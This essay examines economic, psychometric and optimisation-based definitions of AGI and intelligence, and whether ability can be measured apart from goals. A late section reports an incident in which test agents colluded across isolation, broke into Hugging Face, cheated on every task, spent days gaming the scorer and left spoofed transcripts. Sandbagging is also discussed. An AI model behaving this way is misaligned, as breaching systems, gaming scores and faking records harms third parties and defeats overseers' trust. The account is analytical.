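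Outperforming people at a job is also different from replacing them. Foresight Institute explains this with the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 20 letters or make 10 drawings in an hour, while a person can write 4 letters or make 1 drawing. The machine is better at both, but it gives up only two letters for each drawing it makes, while the person gives up four. If the person trades the machine three letters for one drawing, both gain. A system could therefore meet the Charter's definition while people still had work to sell, though they might not earn enough to live on. The same page quotes the economist Robin Hanson on the possibility of machines doing almost all jobs for less than a human subsistence wage.

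Aguilera Briones rated how well the Charter's definition could settle a public dispute about whether AGI had arrived. He used five criteria: whether people can test the definition, whether it requires breadth, whether it takes an explicit position on autonomy, whether it specifies whom or what to compare the system with, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. The Charter's definition got "partial" on all five. The definitions based on psychological tests and on efficient learning each got "high" on three. These ratings are one person's judgement, but the table above shows how much the Charter's definition leaves open.

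Aguilera Briones's main criticism is that economic value isn't a property of thinking. A system can displace a worker because it is cheap or because its owner can run it on a huge scale. Self-service tills, for example, replaced some cashiers by getting customers to scan their own shopping, even though the tills don't reason like cashiers. A system could also match human thinking at a task nobody is paid to do. He accepts that an economic definition may suit a forecast of what AI will do to jobs, but objects to presenting it as a direct measurement of cognition without further argument.

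### A contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay its costs. What Microsoft was buying therefore depended on where AGI began. According to the press report that Willison quotes, a 2023 agreement set the threshold at about $100 billion in profits. The agreement required systems that could generate those profits, so OpenAI didn't necessarily have to earn the money first.

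Fletcher and Khan ask what it would mean for an AI to "generate" a profit. It could mean that the AI itself has to create new economic value. If ordinary income from a product is enough, reaching the threshold is only a matter of time. They estimate from the revenue of Microsoft's Copilot that it would take perhaps ten years. A product that steadily earned $10 billion a year would then count as AGI in its tenth year, even if nobody had improved it since the first.

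They also suspect that the threshold encouraged delay and vagueness about what the models could do. The two companies had opposite interests, since Microsoft would have lost its rights if AGI were declared. The agreement OpenAI announced in October 2025 reduced the stakes. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the expert panel verified AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue until the panel did so. A lot of money still depended on the panel's verdict, but the announcement included no definition of AGI for the panel to apply.

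In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. Two months later they abandoned it and used fixed dates instead. Under the terms of 27 April, Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap.

The companies may have had other reasons for the change, so it isn't strong evidence that AGI can't be defined economically. But it does show how much depends on who applies the definition. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it internally without disclosing how. He doesn't think this makes the definition false, but he points out that economic definitions are useful to a company that wants investors to believe AGI is close or regulators to believe it is far away, and that the same company can want both.

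### Who says AGI has arrived

On his podcast in March 2026, Lex Fridman proposed an economic definition of AGI as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. His guest Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said he thought we had achieved AGI. Huang noted that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and imagined an AI agent creating an app that became briefly popular. He said there was no chance that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia.

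Huang's reading lets a lucky hit count as general intelligence. If 100,000 unimpressive agents each launched an app with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, there would be a 63% chance of at least one hit. A company that briefly reached a billion dollars would be evidence that its agent had succeeded once, and observers would need to see the same agent succeed repeatedly to infer much about its ability.

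Greg Brockman suggested in September that people might look back on GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI, which is hard to reconcile with his company's Charter. Astra's results on games and mathematics problems are impressive, but they can't show that it outperforms humans at most paid work, because very little of that work consists of either. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has also suggested that current models may have reached a kind of AGI, noting that Claude's coding was comparable to that of the company's top engineers. Programming is very valuable, but it is only one occupation. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI claims that GPT-4, which scored 27% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, was already a form of AGI.

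### Two tests built from paid work

Researchers have started to test models directly on paid work. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compared the model's product with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for its GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

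The Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, produced very different results. It consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for money, including animations, architectural plans and video games. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost more than $600. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

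Within about a month, AI matched experts nearly half the time on one test and failed almost always on another. Some of the gap comes from the kinds of work tested. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well, while many freelance projects need specialised design software and trained visual judgement.

Length probably matters even more. A GDPval task comes with its materials and clear instructions, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. In a long project, one bad mistake can spoil all the work. Suppose an agent gets each step of a project right 90% of the time, and the client will reject the project if any of its 30 steps is wrong. The agent would succeed on only about 4% of projects, even though it would score 90% on a test of single steps.

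Comparison with a human can also raise a model's score. If the expert's brief in GDPval is mediocre, a mediocre brief from the model will tie with it. In the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, the freelancer's project had already satisfied a paying client.

GDPval is more relevant to an employer who wants help with a memo, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to one who wants to hand over an entire project. Neither test settles the Charter's question, because GDPval's tasks come from work done mostly on computers and the Remote Labor Index leaves out all work that has to be done in person. The 2.5% figure is also a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

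### Hanson's production function

Neither percentage includes the cost of running the system. Hanson, whose economic approach to intelligence prompted Yudkowsky's list of criteria, wanted a description that included inputs. In 2008 he proposed describing a mind by a production function, which economists use to relate a factory's output to its labour and machinery. According to *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, the function shows how much a system produces on any one task with given inputs and a given design.

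Suppose two programs translate documents, and their only input is the number of processors, *C*. Program A translates 20√*C* pages an hour and program B translates 5*C*:

| Processors | Program A (pages) | Program B (pages) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 16 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 | 200 | 500 |

Yudkowsky had suggested measuring intelligence by optimisation power divided by the resources used. Hanson replied that dividing by resources makes little sense, and the table shows why. Program A translates 10 pages an hour per processor when it has four processors but only 2 when it has a hundred, so the ratio gives the same program different scores. The production function gives the output for each number of processors, which also shows how much an extra one adds. At 100 processors, one more adds about one page an hour to A's output and five to B's.

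If intelligence is a production function, the gift of ten billion dollars makes its recipient richer but no more intelligent, because the money adds inputs without changing the function. Hanson kept this distinction in his book *The Age of Em*. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage that explains "smarter" as better able to do a wide range of mental tasks "given fixed resources". This is more careful than the Charter's definition, which ignores resources.

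### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was naive. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. If program A does better with four processors and program B does better with a hundred, neither ranks above the other. But he insisted that resources had to count somehow, because otherwise natural selection, which produced eyes and wings, might look as intelligent as a human engineer. With natural selection's 3.85 billion years and as many experiments, he thought, human engineers would have made overwhelmingly better products.

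Yudkowsky objects mostly to the next step, which is combining different tasks into one measure. A production function describes one task, so adding up translation, surgery and cleaning requires a common unit, and economists use market prices. Yudkowsky replies that this "just palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". Somebody still has to judge what each thing is worth, and a society with stupid hedge funds will get stupid valuations. Even if millions of buyers usually judge better than a committee of researchers, as a defender could argue, the measure still depends on how well those buyers think, which is part of what we wanted to measure.

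We also can't use prices to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the prices depend on the economy itself. Suppose economy X produces 10 tonnes of wheat and 2 of steel, while Y produces 4 of wheat and 5 of steel. At X's prices, where steel costs the same as wheat, X's output is worth 12 tonnes of wheat and Y's is worth 9. At Y's prices, where steel costs four times as much as wheat, X's output is worth 18 and Y's is worth 24. Which economy produces more value therefore depends on whose prices we use. Yudkowsky adds that a more powerful system might value its resources very differently from how we value ours, so we can't assume our prices apply when we assess it.

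The same problem comes up inside a single mind. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a well-designed AI would balance its resources so that it could gain nothing by moving a little computing power from one task to another. This would give the AI something like an internal currency. But if an observer finds that a program would swap two units of processing for one unit of memory, memory might be twice as valuable to it, or the program might be bad at using its processors. The observer can't tell which without already knowing how intelligent the program is.

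Another objection is that information is hard to count, which matters especially for AI because most of what language models produce is information. Economists can count tonnes of steel because one tonne can replace another, but two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, so every worthwhile piece of information is unique. Yudkowsky asks how much he has used and how much he has produced when he draws on a thousand memories to write an essay. The Remote Labor Index offers a partial answer, since each of its projects is unique and has a price. But the price shows what one client would pay for one job, so it can't establish that a $600 animation took three times as much thinking as a $200 one.

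Finally, Yudkowsky warns against using wages to estimate what more intelligence would be worth. Economists can study how pay varies with IQ, but their data cover only differences among humans. His example is a chimpanzee, which no one would pay to run a hedge fund. No study of how much more a fund manager earns with an IQ of 130 instead of 120 would have predicted that. Extrapolating from the same data to machines smarter than humans is just as risky. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson says that people who expect an explosion in machine intelligence often assume that the modest extra pay of clever people vastly understates what they contribute to AI research. He doubts this, and thinks intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than elsewhere. Since both sides accept the same wage data, those data alone can't settle the disagreement.

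These objections weaken the case for market value as a measure of intelligence much more than the case for the production function itself. A researcher can still plot a program's output on one task against its inputs without using prices.

### Betterness

Hanson later used the link between intelligence and usefulness to make a different argument in "The Betterness Explosion" (June 2011), which Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists among his main pieces in his long debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson compared the hope for a general theory of intelligence with the hope for a general theory of "betterness". People keep finding ways to make better tea and better cars, but nobody expects one discovery to improve everything at once. If "intelligence" means whatever makes a mind more useful, it might also cover many unrelated improvements.

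Similarly, a house is worth more if it has a sound roof, a short walk to the station and quiet neighbours. The term "house value" is meaningful, and estate agents can measure that value, but it is not a separate ingredient that a builder could add.

Hanson was arguing against the idea that a small team could build an AI that improved its own design and overtook the rest of the world within days or months. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, he compares brains to cities and economies, where the overall design matters less than having many capable parts. He also thinks that many separate parts of the brain contribute to each task, which would explain why people's scores on different tests correlate. This is close to Thomson's old argument that 100 unrelated skills could produce what looks like a general factor. If Hanson is right, making a mind better at everything means improving many parts,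 and a small team is unlikely to do that faster than everyone else combined.

The comparison with tea and cars has a weakness, because good tea and good cars have almost nothing in common, while different mental abilities might share a cause that somebody could increase. Whether they do is a question of fact that defining intelligence as usefulness doesn't answer.

### Scott Alexander's defence of the general concept

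The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that "intelligence" is a useful concept in the same way that "strength" is. When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at things such as lifting weights, wrestling and gripping. The word "strength" is useful because these abilities tend to go together, and it doesn't need to refer to a single essence. People could reasonably drop the word if arm strength turned out to be unrelated to grip strength or to winning fights.

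He compares the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands, which is 0.76, with the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, which is 0.72. Neither correlation is perfect, and it may be impossible to say whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, or whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven. But Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler. Garry Kasparov's IQ score of 135 is also consistent with abilities being correlated, but imperfectly, since it is surprisingly low for the best chess player in the world and surprisingly high for someone known only for chess.

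Scott Alexander then suggests that the shared cause might be having more neurons and more opportunity to learn. Animals with more neurons and more time to learn tend to be better at a wide range of mental tasks. In AI, developers who tried to program an understanding of grammar or vision by hand kept losing to those who built a bigger neural network and gave it more data. Richard Sutton called this the "bitter lesson". GPT-4 was better than GPT-2 at almost everything, without anyone having to improve its spelling and arithmetic separately. If Alexander is right, we would expect to find the common factor that appears in AI benchmark scores.

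He illustrates an "intelligence explosion" with a box of steroids that has a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open the box can take the steroids and become stronger. Strength can lead to more strength in this way even though it is only a bundle of related abilities. Likewise, a machine good enough at designing chips could help to build a bigger machine. He says this shows that the explosion is a coherent idea, not that it will happen.

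This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence is too miscellaneous to grow. Hanson published his reasons in 2016, before large language models, and their progress has supported Scott Alexander's view that one ingredient can improve many abilities at once. It has done less to refute Hanson's doubt that a small team could get ahead of everyone else. Hanson already thought that better hardware drove better algorithms and that clever designs mattered only modestly, which is close to the bitter lesson. If the main ingredient is computing power, rivals can buy it too, and a team with a tiny share of the world's resources has no obvious way to take the lead. It would need a machine that found an improvement its rivals couldn't soon copy.

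The defence also doesn't extend from intelligence to usefulness as a whole. A larger model may get better at law and medicine together because it uses the same network for both. But a larger network won't give the model a licence to prescribe drugs or make a nervous patient trust it, and it will usually make each answer more expensive.

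## Can ability be measured apart from what a system wants?

Even a very capable system is useless to someone if it isn't trying to do what they want. Suppose two translators know French and English equally well. One tries to convey the meaning of every sentence. The other wants to mislead the reader, and always chooses a plausible English sentence that means something else. A tester who marks their work for accuracy will pass the first and fail the second, just as they would fail someone who knows no French. The score therefore depends on both ability and aim. An editor who only needs accurate translations may not care why the second translator failed, but anyone who wants to know how well he could translate if he tried to be accurate has to separate his ability from his aim.

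### Equal skill with the opposite aim

In Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, an agent's score depends entirely on the rewards it collects, which can't be negative. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish agents as well as reward them. They also define each agent's "dual", which acts as the original would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards.

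In a game of ten presses with two buttons, one button always gives a reward of 0.1 and the other always gives −0.1. The original agent tries each button once and then keeps pressing the one with the positive reward, finishing with 0.8. Its dual also tries each button once but then keeps pressing the other, finishing with −0.8. Both agents have to remember and compare the same two results.

Most games are less balanced than this, and an agent may be able to win a lot in a game but lose only a little. Alexander and Hutter therefore give every environment a dual too, which works in the same way except that its rewards have the opposite signs. They prove that the dual agent's total in any environment is the negative of the original agent's total in that environment's dual. The two agents face the same situations with the signs changed, so they take the same actions. If the original earns 0.8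 in some game and 0.2 in the reversed game, the results are:

| | Game | Reversed game | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Dual agent | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 |

The sums are exact opposites, but universal intelligence also multiplies each total by the environment's weight. If both games have a weight of 1/8, the agents score 0.125 and −0.125. If the original game has a weight of 1/4 and the reversed game 1/8, they score 0.225 and −0.15, which are no longer opposites.

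The weights come from the reference machine, the programming language that determines how complex each environment is. Alexander and Hutter show how to build a machine that gives every environment the same complexity as its dual. They start with an ordinary language and require every program to begin with the keyword POS or NEG, where NEG tells the machine to reverse the rewards. Changing one keyword then turns a program for any environment into an equally long program for its dual. On a machine with this symmetry, a dual agent's universal intelligence is exactly the negative of the original's:

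Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

This gives researchers a reason to prefer some reference machines over others, which Leike and Hutter had been looking for. It doesn't single out one machine, because the same method works on many languages.

On a symmetric machine, an agent that ignores rewards scores zero. Changing the signs of the rewards makes no difference to what it does, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal its own negative. Zero seems right for an agent that presses the same button forever, because whatever it gains by luck in one game it loses in the reversed game. But the mathematician who ignores the rewards to work on her theorem also scores zero, which seems wrong.

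### Ignoring the minus sign

A student who guesses every answer on a 20-question true-or-false test has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right, and the same chance of getting them all wrong. A student who gets them all wrong probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Alexander and Hutter use a similar example to argue that the absolute value of an agent's score (the score without any minus sign) might be a better measure of intelligence. They also quote Socrates, who says that an ignorant person who wants to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident, while a wise one can lie consistently.

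They decline to choose between the two versions. They think the ordinary score measures performance, and its absolute value measures an agent's ability to push rewards consistently to one extreme or the other.

Alexander and Hutter also point out that someone who knew an agent's score was negative could benefit as much from it as from its dual by swapping the rewards and punishments. The agent's usefulness would then depend on whether its owner understood it. But the sign of the score may be hard to determine. They describe a symmetric machine on which no program can work out the sign for every agent, and they leave open whether a better machine exists.

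The absolute value helps only when an agent wants the opposite of what the tester rewards, and an agent could want many other things. The mathematician still scores zero. So does another of Alexander and Hutter's agents, which tosses a coin at the start of each game to decide whether to act throughout as some skilled agent or as that agent's dual. Its gains and losses cancel on average, however skilled the original agent is.

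### Counting bits by the system's own preferences

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power avoids this problem because it ranks outcomes by the system's own preferences instead of the tester's rewards. If only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one the system reached, the system has shown 10 bits of optimisation power, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such proposals, gives the example of a system that gets the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good, so the system has shown 2 bits.

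Suppose a heating panel has 1,024 settings, each of which produces a different temperature. One program prefers the room as hot as possible, another prefers it as cold as possible, and each finds its favourite setting. Both score 10 bits, because each has picked out one setting in 1,024, although an owner who is cold will want only the first program. A mathematician who proves the theorem she wanted to prove also scores well, since very few arrangements of symbols prove it.

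A system's optimisation power, measured in bits, can differ greatly from the benefit it produces, even when the system and its owner want the same thing. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* describes a problem whose solutions have values between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. By contrast, *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and putting it in the right position takes only one bit.

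A single outcome may also be lucky. In a comment on *The Futility of Intelligence*, a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row and concludes that he is a genius. His wins amount to 4 bits, but one in sixteen ordinary generals would do as well by chance. If one general in a hundred is a genius who always wins, and the rest win half their battles, four victories raise the probability that he is a genius from 1% to only about 14%, while ten would raise it to 91%. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* partly deals with luck by averaging the bits over all of an action's possible outcomes. That average is closer to a measure of ability, but calculating it requires knowing what else could have happened.

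### What did the system prefer?

Any outcome is the best possible under some set of preferences. After a lottery draw, someone could claim that the lottery had wanted those six numbers to win and therefore showed great optimisation power. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* blocks this claim by assigning such complicated desires a very low probability before the draw.

*Measuring Optimization Power* adds a test based on description length. Saying that a system wants something is useful only if it predicts more than an equally short description that mentions no goal. Suppose that 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence. Saying that a mind wanted exactly that sequence saves nothing, because describing what it wanted takes 30 bits, as many as writing down the sequence. It also doesn't help to say that a coin which always lands heads wants to land heads, since "it always lands heads"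 is just as short and predicts just as much. But a chess champion's opponent can predict that she will win even though he can't predict her moves, so the short assumption that she is trying to win gives him a lot of information.

A tester who doesn't know what a system wants or how able it is must infer both from the same behaviour. A player who loses a game of chess might be a weak player who wanted to win or a strong one who wanted to lose. Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to infer the preferences and some to infer the power, then checking whether together they predict what happens next. For example, a tester could study ten games, decide what the player seems to want, and predict the next ten.

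This should work on the dishonest translator, because his mistakes all mislead in plausible ways, whereas someone who knows no French would make haphazard ones. It would work much less well if he were pretending to know no French, because he could make haphazard mistakes on purpose.

### Which outcomes count as possible?

Outcomes are easy to count on a panel with 1,024 settings, but real outcomes don't come in a list, so an observer has to decide what share of the total each one makes up. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* uses a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing or took some standard action. Ten bits then means that an outcome at least this good had a 1 in 1,024 chance under the default distribution.

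One commenter there compares getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert. The outcome is the same, but its default chance is much lower in the desert, so getting a taco there shows more bits. That matches common sense, but somebody first has to say how likely tacos are in each place, and the commenter thinks that choosing this default is "the entire problem".

The same commenter imagines an agent with two buttons, one that brings about the best world by the agent's preferences and one that produces a taco. If the outcome is compared with every conceivable world, pressing the first button shows vastly more optimisation power than pressing the second, though it takes no more skill. If it is compared with pressing a button at random, the first shows only 1 bit. The commenter objects that much of what a score measures may be the agent's surroundings. The gift of ten billion dollars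 raises the same problem, because it gives the agent better options.

Ranking outcomes also hides how much better one is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or nearly as bad as the worst. A utility function contains this information, but its numbers have no natural zero to measure from. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers using the worst outcome as zero, but finds that adding an even worse outcome with no chance of happening would then change the score. The paper does not settle on a better measure.

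### Ten million bits and a song

A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gives a counter-example with two tasks. In the first, a program has to output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success shows 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power. In the second, the ten million bits have to form a music file that plays a nice-sounding song. Many more strings qualify, so success shows less optimisation power. But composing a song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can do almost instantly.

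Yudkowsky replies that the first task looks easy only because we think of the short program without noticing any effort. It would be the harder of the two for someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed. A commenter objects that these limits change the problem. If the tester also told that person how close each attempt came, they could improve a string step by step, and the first task would be easy again.

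The counter-example shows that bits don't measure difficulty, while the reply shows that difficulty depends on who is searching and what help they get. Bits are therefore more useful for comparing two systems on the same task than for comparing one system's results on two tasks. Yudkowsky wanted to measure efficiency across many domains, and never equated intelligence with bits in a single one. Measuring across domains would help here, because a program that can only print zeros does badly at everything else.

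### Is the goal in the system or in the observer?

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that there is always a fact about what a system wants for a tester to discover. Daniel Dennett called explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires "the intentional stance". Following Dennett, *The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016) contrasts people who understand a system by its outcomes, and so give it a goal, with people who understand it by its mechanisms.

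It is useful for someone living in a house to know that the thermostat keeps the temperature constant, so for them it has that goal, but it has no goal for the person repairing it, who is better served by facts about its parts. Similarly, a weak player does best to treat a chess program as trying to checkmate him. The programmer who wrote it, and knows that it doesn't look many moves ahead, may beat it by thinking about how it works.

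*Measuring Optimization Power* goes further, suggesting that a powerful enough mind might not need to think of humans as having goals, because it could model our brains as machinery. *Grokking the intentional stance* includes the view that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) also treats the stance as an optional perspective, and tries to state mathematically how describing a system by its goals and beliefs relates to describing it by its behaviour alone.

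*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines attempts to estimate goal-directedness from behaviour and to find goals in a model's internal states. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

Observers may choose whether to describe a system as having goals, but some descriptions predict its behaviour better than others. In an earlier note, Sutton retells William James's comparison between an air bubble and a frog. A bubble rising through water gets stuck under an upturned jar and stays there, while a frog keeps trying until it finds a way round. An observer who assumes that the frog wants to reach the surface will correctly predict that it escapes other traps too, but the same assumption about the bubble leads to wrong predictions.

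*Measuring goal-directedness* (2024) turns this into a number. A researcher models the system as a network of causes and effects, proposes which part is a decision and what goal it serves, and measures how accurately that proposal can predict the system's behaviour. Suppose a mouse has to turn left or right, and turns towards the cheese nine times out of ten. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the assumption that the mouse wants cheese scores about 0.53. The researcher also has to vary the cheese's position, because a mouse that always turned left would look like a cheese seeker if the cheese were always on the left.

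The result depends on the goal that the researcher proposes, so Rajcic and Søgaard are partly right. But two researchers who propose the same goal and build the same model should get the same number. The number also doesn't measure ability, since a mouse that always finds the cheese in a two-way maze is as goal-directed as possible but hardly needs to be clever.

AI testers use rougher scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, describes FIT-Eval, a test that grades a system's purpose by whether the system forms a stable goal and keeps to it when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. Systems that only react get the lowest grade. The test grades foresight and volition separately, so a system could score high for keeping to its goal and low for predicting consequences.

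### Testing a system that may not be trying

Given these difficulties, a tester might stop trying to identify a system's goals and report only what it did. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do under a stated test procedure, and does not infer intentions from outputs. It uses "deception", for example, as a label for a kind of output and makes no claim about a motive.

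If a system produces a bad translation in a test, the tester can't be sure whether it can't translate or didn't try. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns of the opposite mistake, inferring good aims from good results. A system with other aims might still do what its users want because doing so helps it, so its success becomes weaker evidence about its aims as it grows more capable. The paper also cautions that evidence of deliberate scheming by AI was limited and often anecdotal.

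Success is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability, though. If a system repeatedly translates difficult passages well, and hasn't seen the translations before, it can translate. If it repeatedly fails, it may be unable to translate or may not be aiming to. Test scores are therefore better at establishing a minimum for what a system can do than a maximum. A tester can raise the minimum by trying other instructions, offering other rewards, or retraining the system on the task, but can't rule out further hidden abilities.

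Some tests avoid part of the problem by giving the system its goal. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long tasks can get before a model fails them too often, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) points out that these limits, called time horizons, show how much a system can do on its own once instructed, but not whether it would act without instructions. That omission matters little to a customer handing over a task, but it matters to someone worried about what a system will do while nobody is directing it.

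### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In his well-known example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

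The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how common they are. People who build intelligent machines may usually give them helpful goals, just as most clever people are not swindlers. Bostrom wrote "nearly" because some combinations are impossible. For example, a system too simple to represent a theorem can't have the goal of proving it.

Alexander and Hutter note that the absolute value of an agent's score would fit Bostrom's thesis better than the ordinary score does. Their dual agents also illustrate the thesis, since for an agent of any skill they can define another that applies the same skill to the opposite end. If the thesis is true, intelligence can still make a system useful, but only if the system also has a suitable aim. Stuart Russell's distinction between intelligent and beneficial machines relies on the same separation of ability from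 aims.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the orthogonality thesis can't support a common argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument's first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point we lose control of it. The second is the thesis itself, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon object that the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first requires general intelligence, which lets people think about almost anything, including whether their goals are worth having. The second requires only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching goals that are already fixed.

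The second premise looks doubtful if both are about general intelligence, because a machine that could think about anything could ask whether paperclips are worth making. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful, because a machine unable to question its goals might not be able to escape our control. Müller and Cannon still think instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

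A defender of the argument can reply that instrumental intelligence would be enough if it were broad. To outwit people, a machine would have to predict their actions, acquire money and computers, and revise failed plans. None of this obviously requires the machine to doubt its final goal. Müller and Cannon could answer that a machine able to think about everything else could also think about its goals, and that excluding this one subject is artificial.

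But a system can think about a goal without giving it up. The swindler might write an excellent essay on why fraud is wrong and go back to work the next morning. A paperclip machine could consider whether paperclips are worth making and judge each answer by how many paperclips it would produce. To rule out such cases, Müller and Cannon would need to add the premise that reasoning well enough about a goal changes it. Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understands a moral truth will want to act on it. Followers of David Hume deny that reasoning alone can create a desire. Bostrom tried to avoid this dispute by defining intelligence narrowly, so that a machine unmoved by moral reasons could still count as intelligent if it was very good at planning.

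This reply seems to answer the charge that the argument changes its meaning halfway through. But its defenders then have to show that broad skill at planning would be enough to defeat human control, without relying on anything else the word "superintelligence" suggests.

Another way to resist Bostrom is to make motivation part of the definition of intelligence. Guan, in *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, observes that people can serve their ends well without intelligence, like a student who blindly follows a taught procedure or a homeowner who profits when local prices rise. Guan concludes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt. On that definition, nobody could measure intelligence apart from what a system wants. The homeowner example supports the definition only weakly, because Bostrom can say that she was lucky rather than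 skilled. The student is a better example, but Legg and Hutter or Chollet would say that the student lacks intelligence because he will fail when the problem changes, which is an explanation that doesn't involve motivation.

### What drove the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six unpaid days investigating at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by an interest in how the test's scorer worked.

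Redwood Research, which studies risks from AI, investigated the agents' behavior with METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Working together for days on a hard technical problem takes considerable ability, but none of this work was useful to OpenAI, which wanted to know how well the agents could do the tasks.

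Much of the agents' earlier behaviour could be described as trying to solve the tasks or as trying to get a high score. These descriptions predict the same actions as long as honest work is the easiest way to score well, but different actions once cheating looks easier. The second fits the July incident far better because it explains the days of varied effort directed at the scorer. James saw the same pattern in the frog, and observers can recognise it without deciding whether the agents wanted anything in the way that people do.

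The incident also shows how a score can mislead in either direction. An agent that spent its time trying to cheat the scorer and failed would have got a low mark despite being very capable, and one that succeeded would have got a high mark for tasks it hadn't done. Reading the agents' own transcripts can help tell these cases apart, but according to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

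## Does market value track ability?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were no use to OpenAI because they were pursuing the wrong goal. But a system can do exactly what its owner wants, do it well, and still earn almost nothing. Economic value can measure intelligence, as the wording of OpenAI's Charter may lead people to assume, only if prices rise and fall with ability, and often they don't.

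### Water, diamonds and translations

In 1776 Adam Smith pointed out that water is far more useful than diamonds but far cheaper. Economists explained why about a century later. A woman would pay nearly anything for her first litre of water each day, which keeps her alive, but much less for her two-hundredth, which she uses to rinse the car. Every litre from the tap costs the same, and she goes on using water until another litre is worth no more to her than its price. The price therefore reflects what the last litre is worth to her and hardly reflects the value of the first. Diamonds are expensive because they are so scarce that even the last one on sale goes to somebody who wants it badly.

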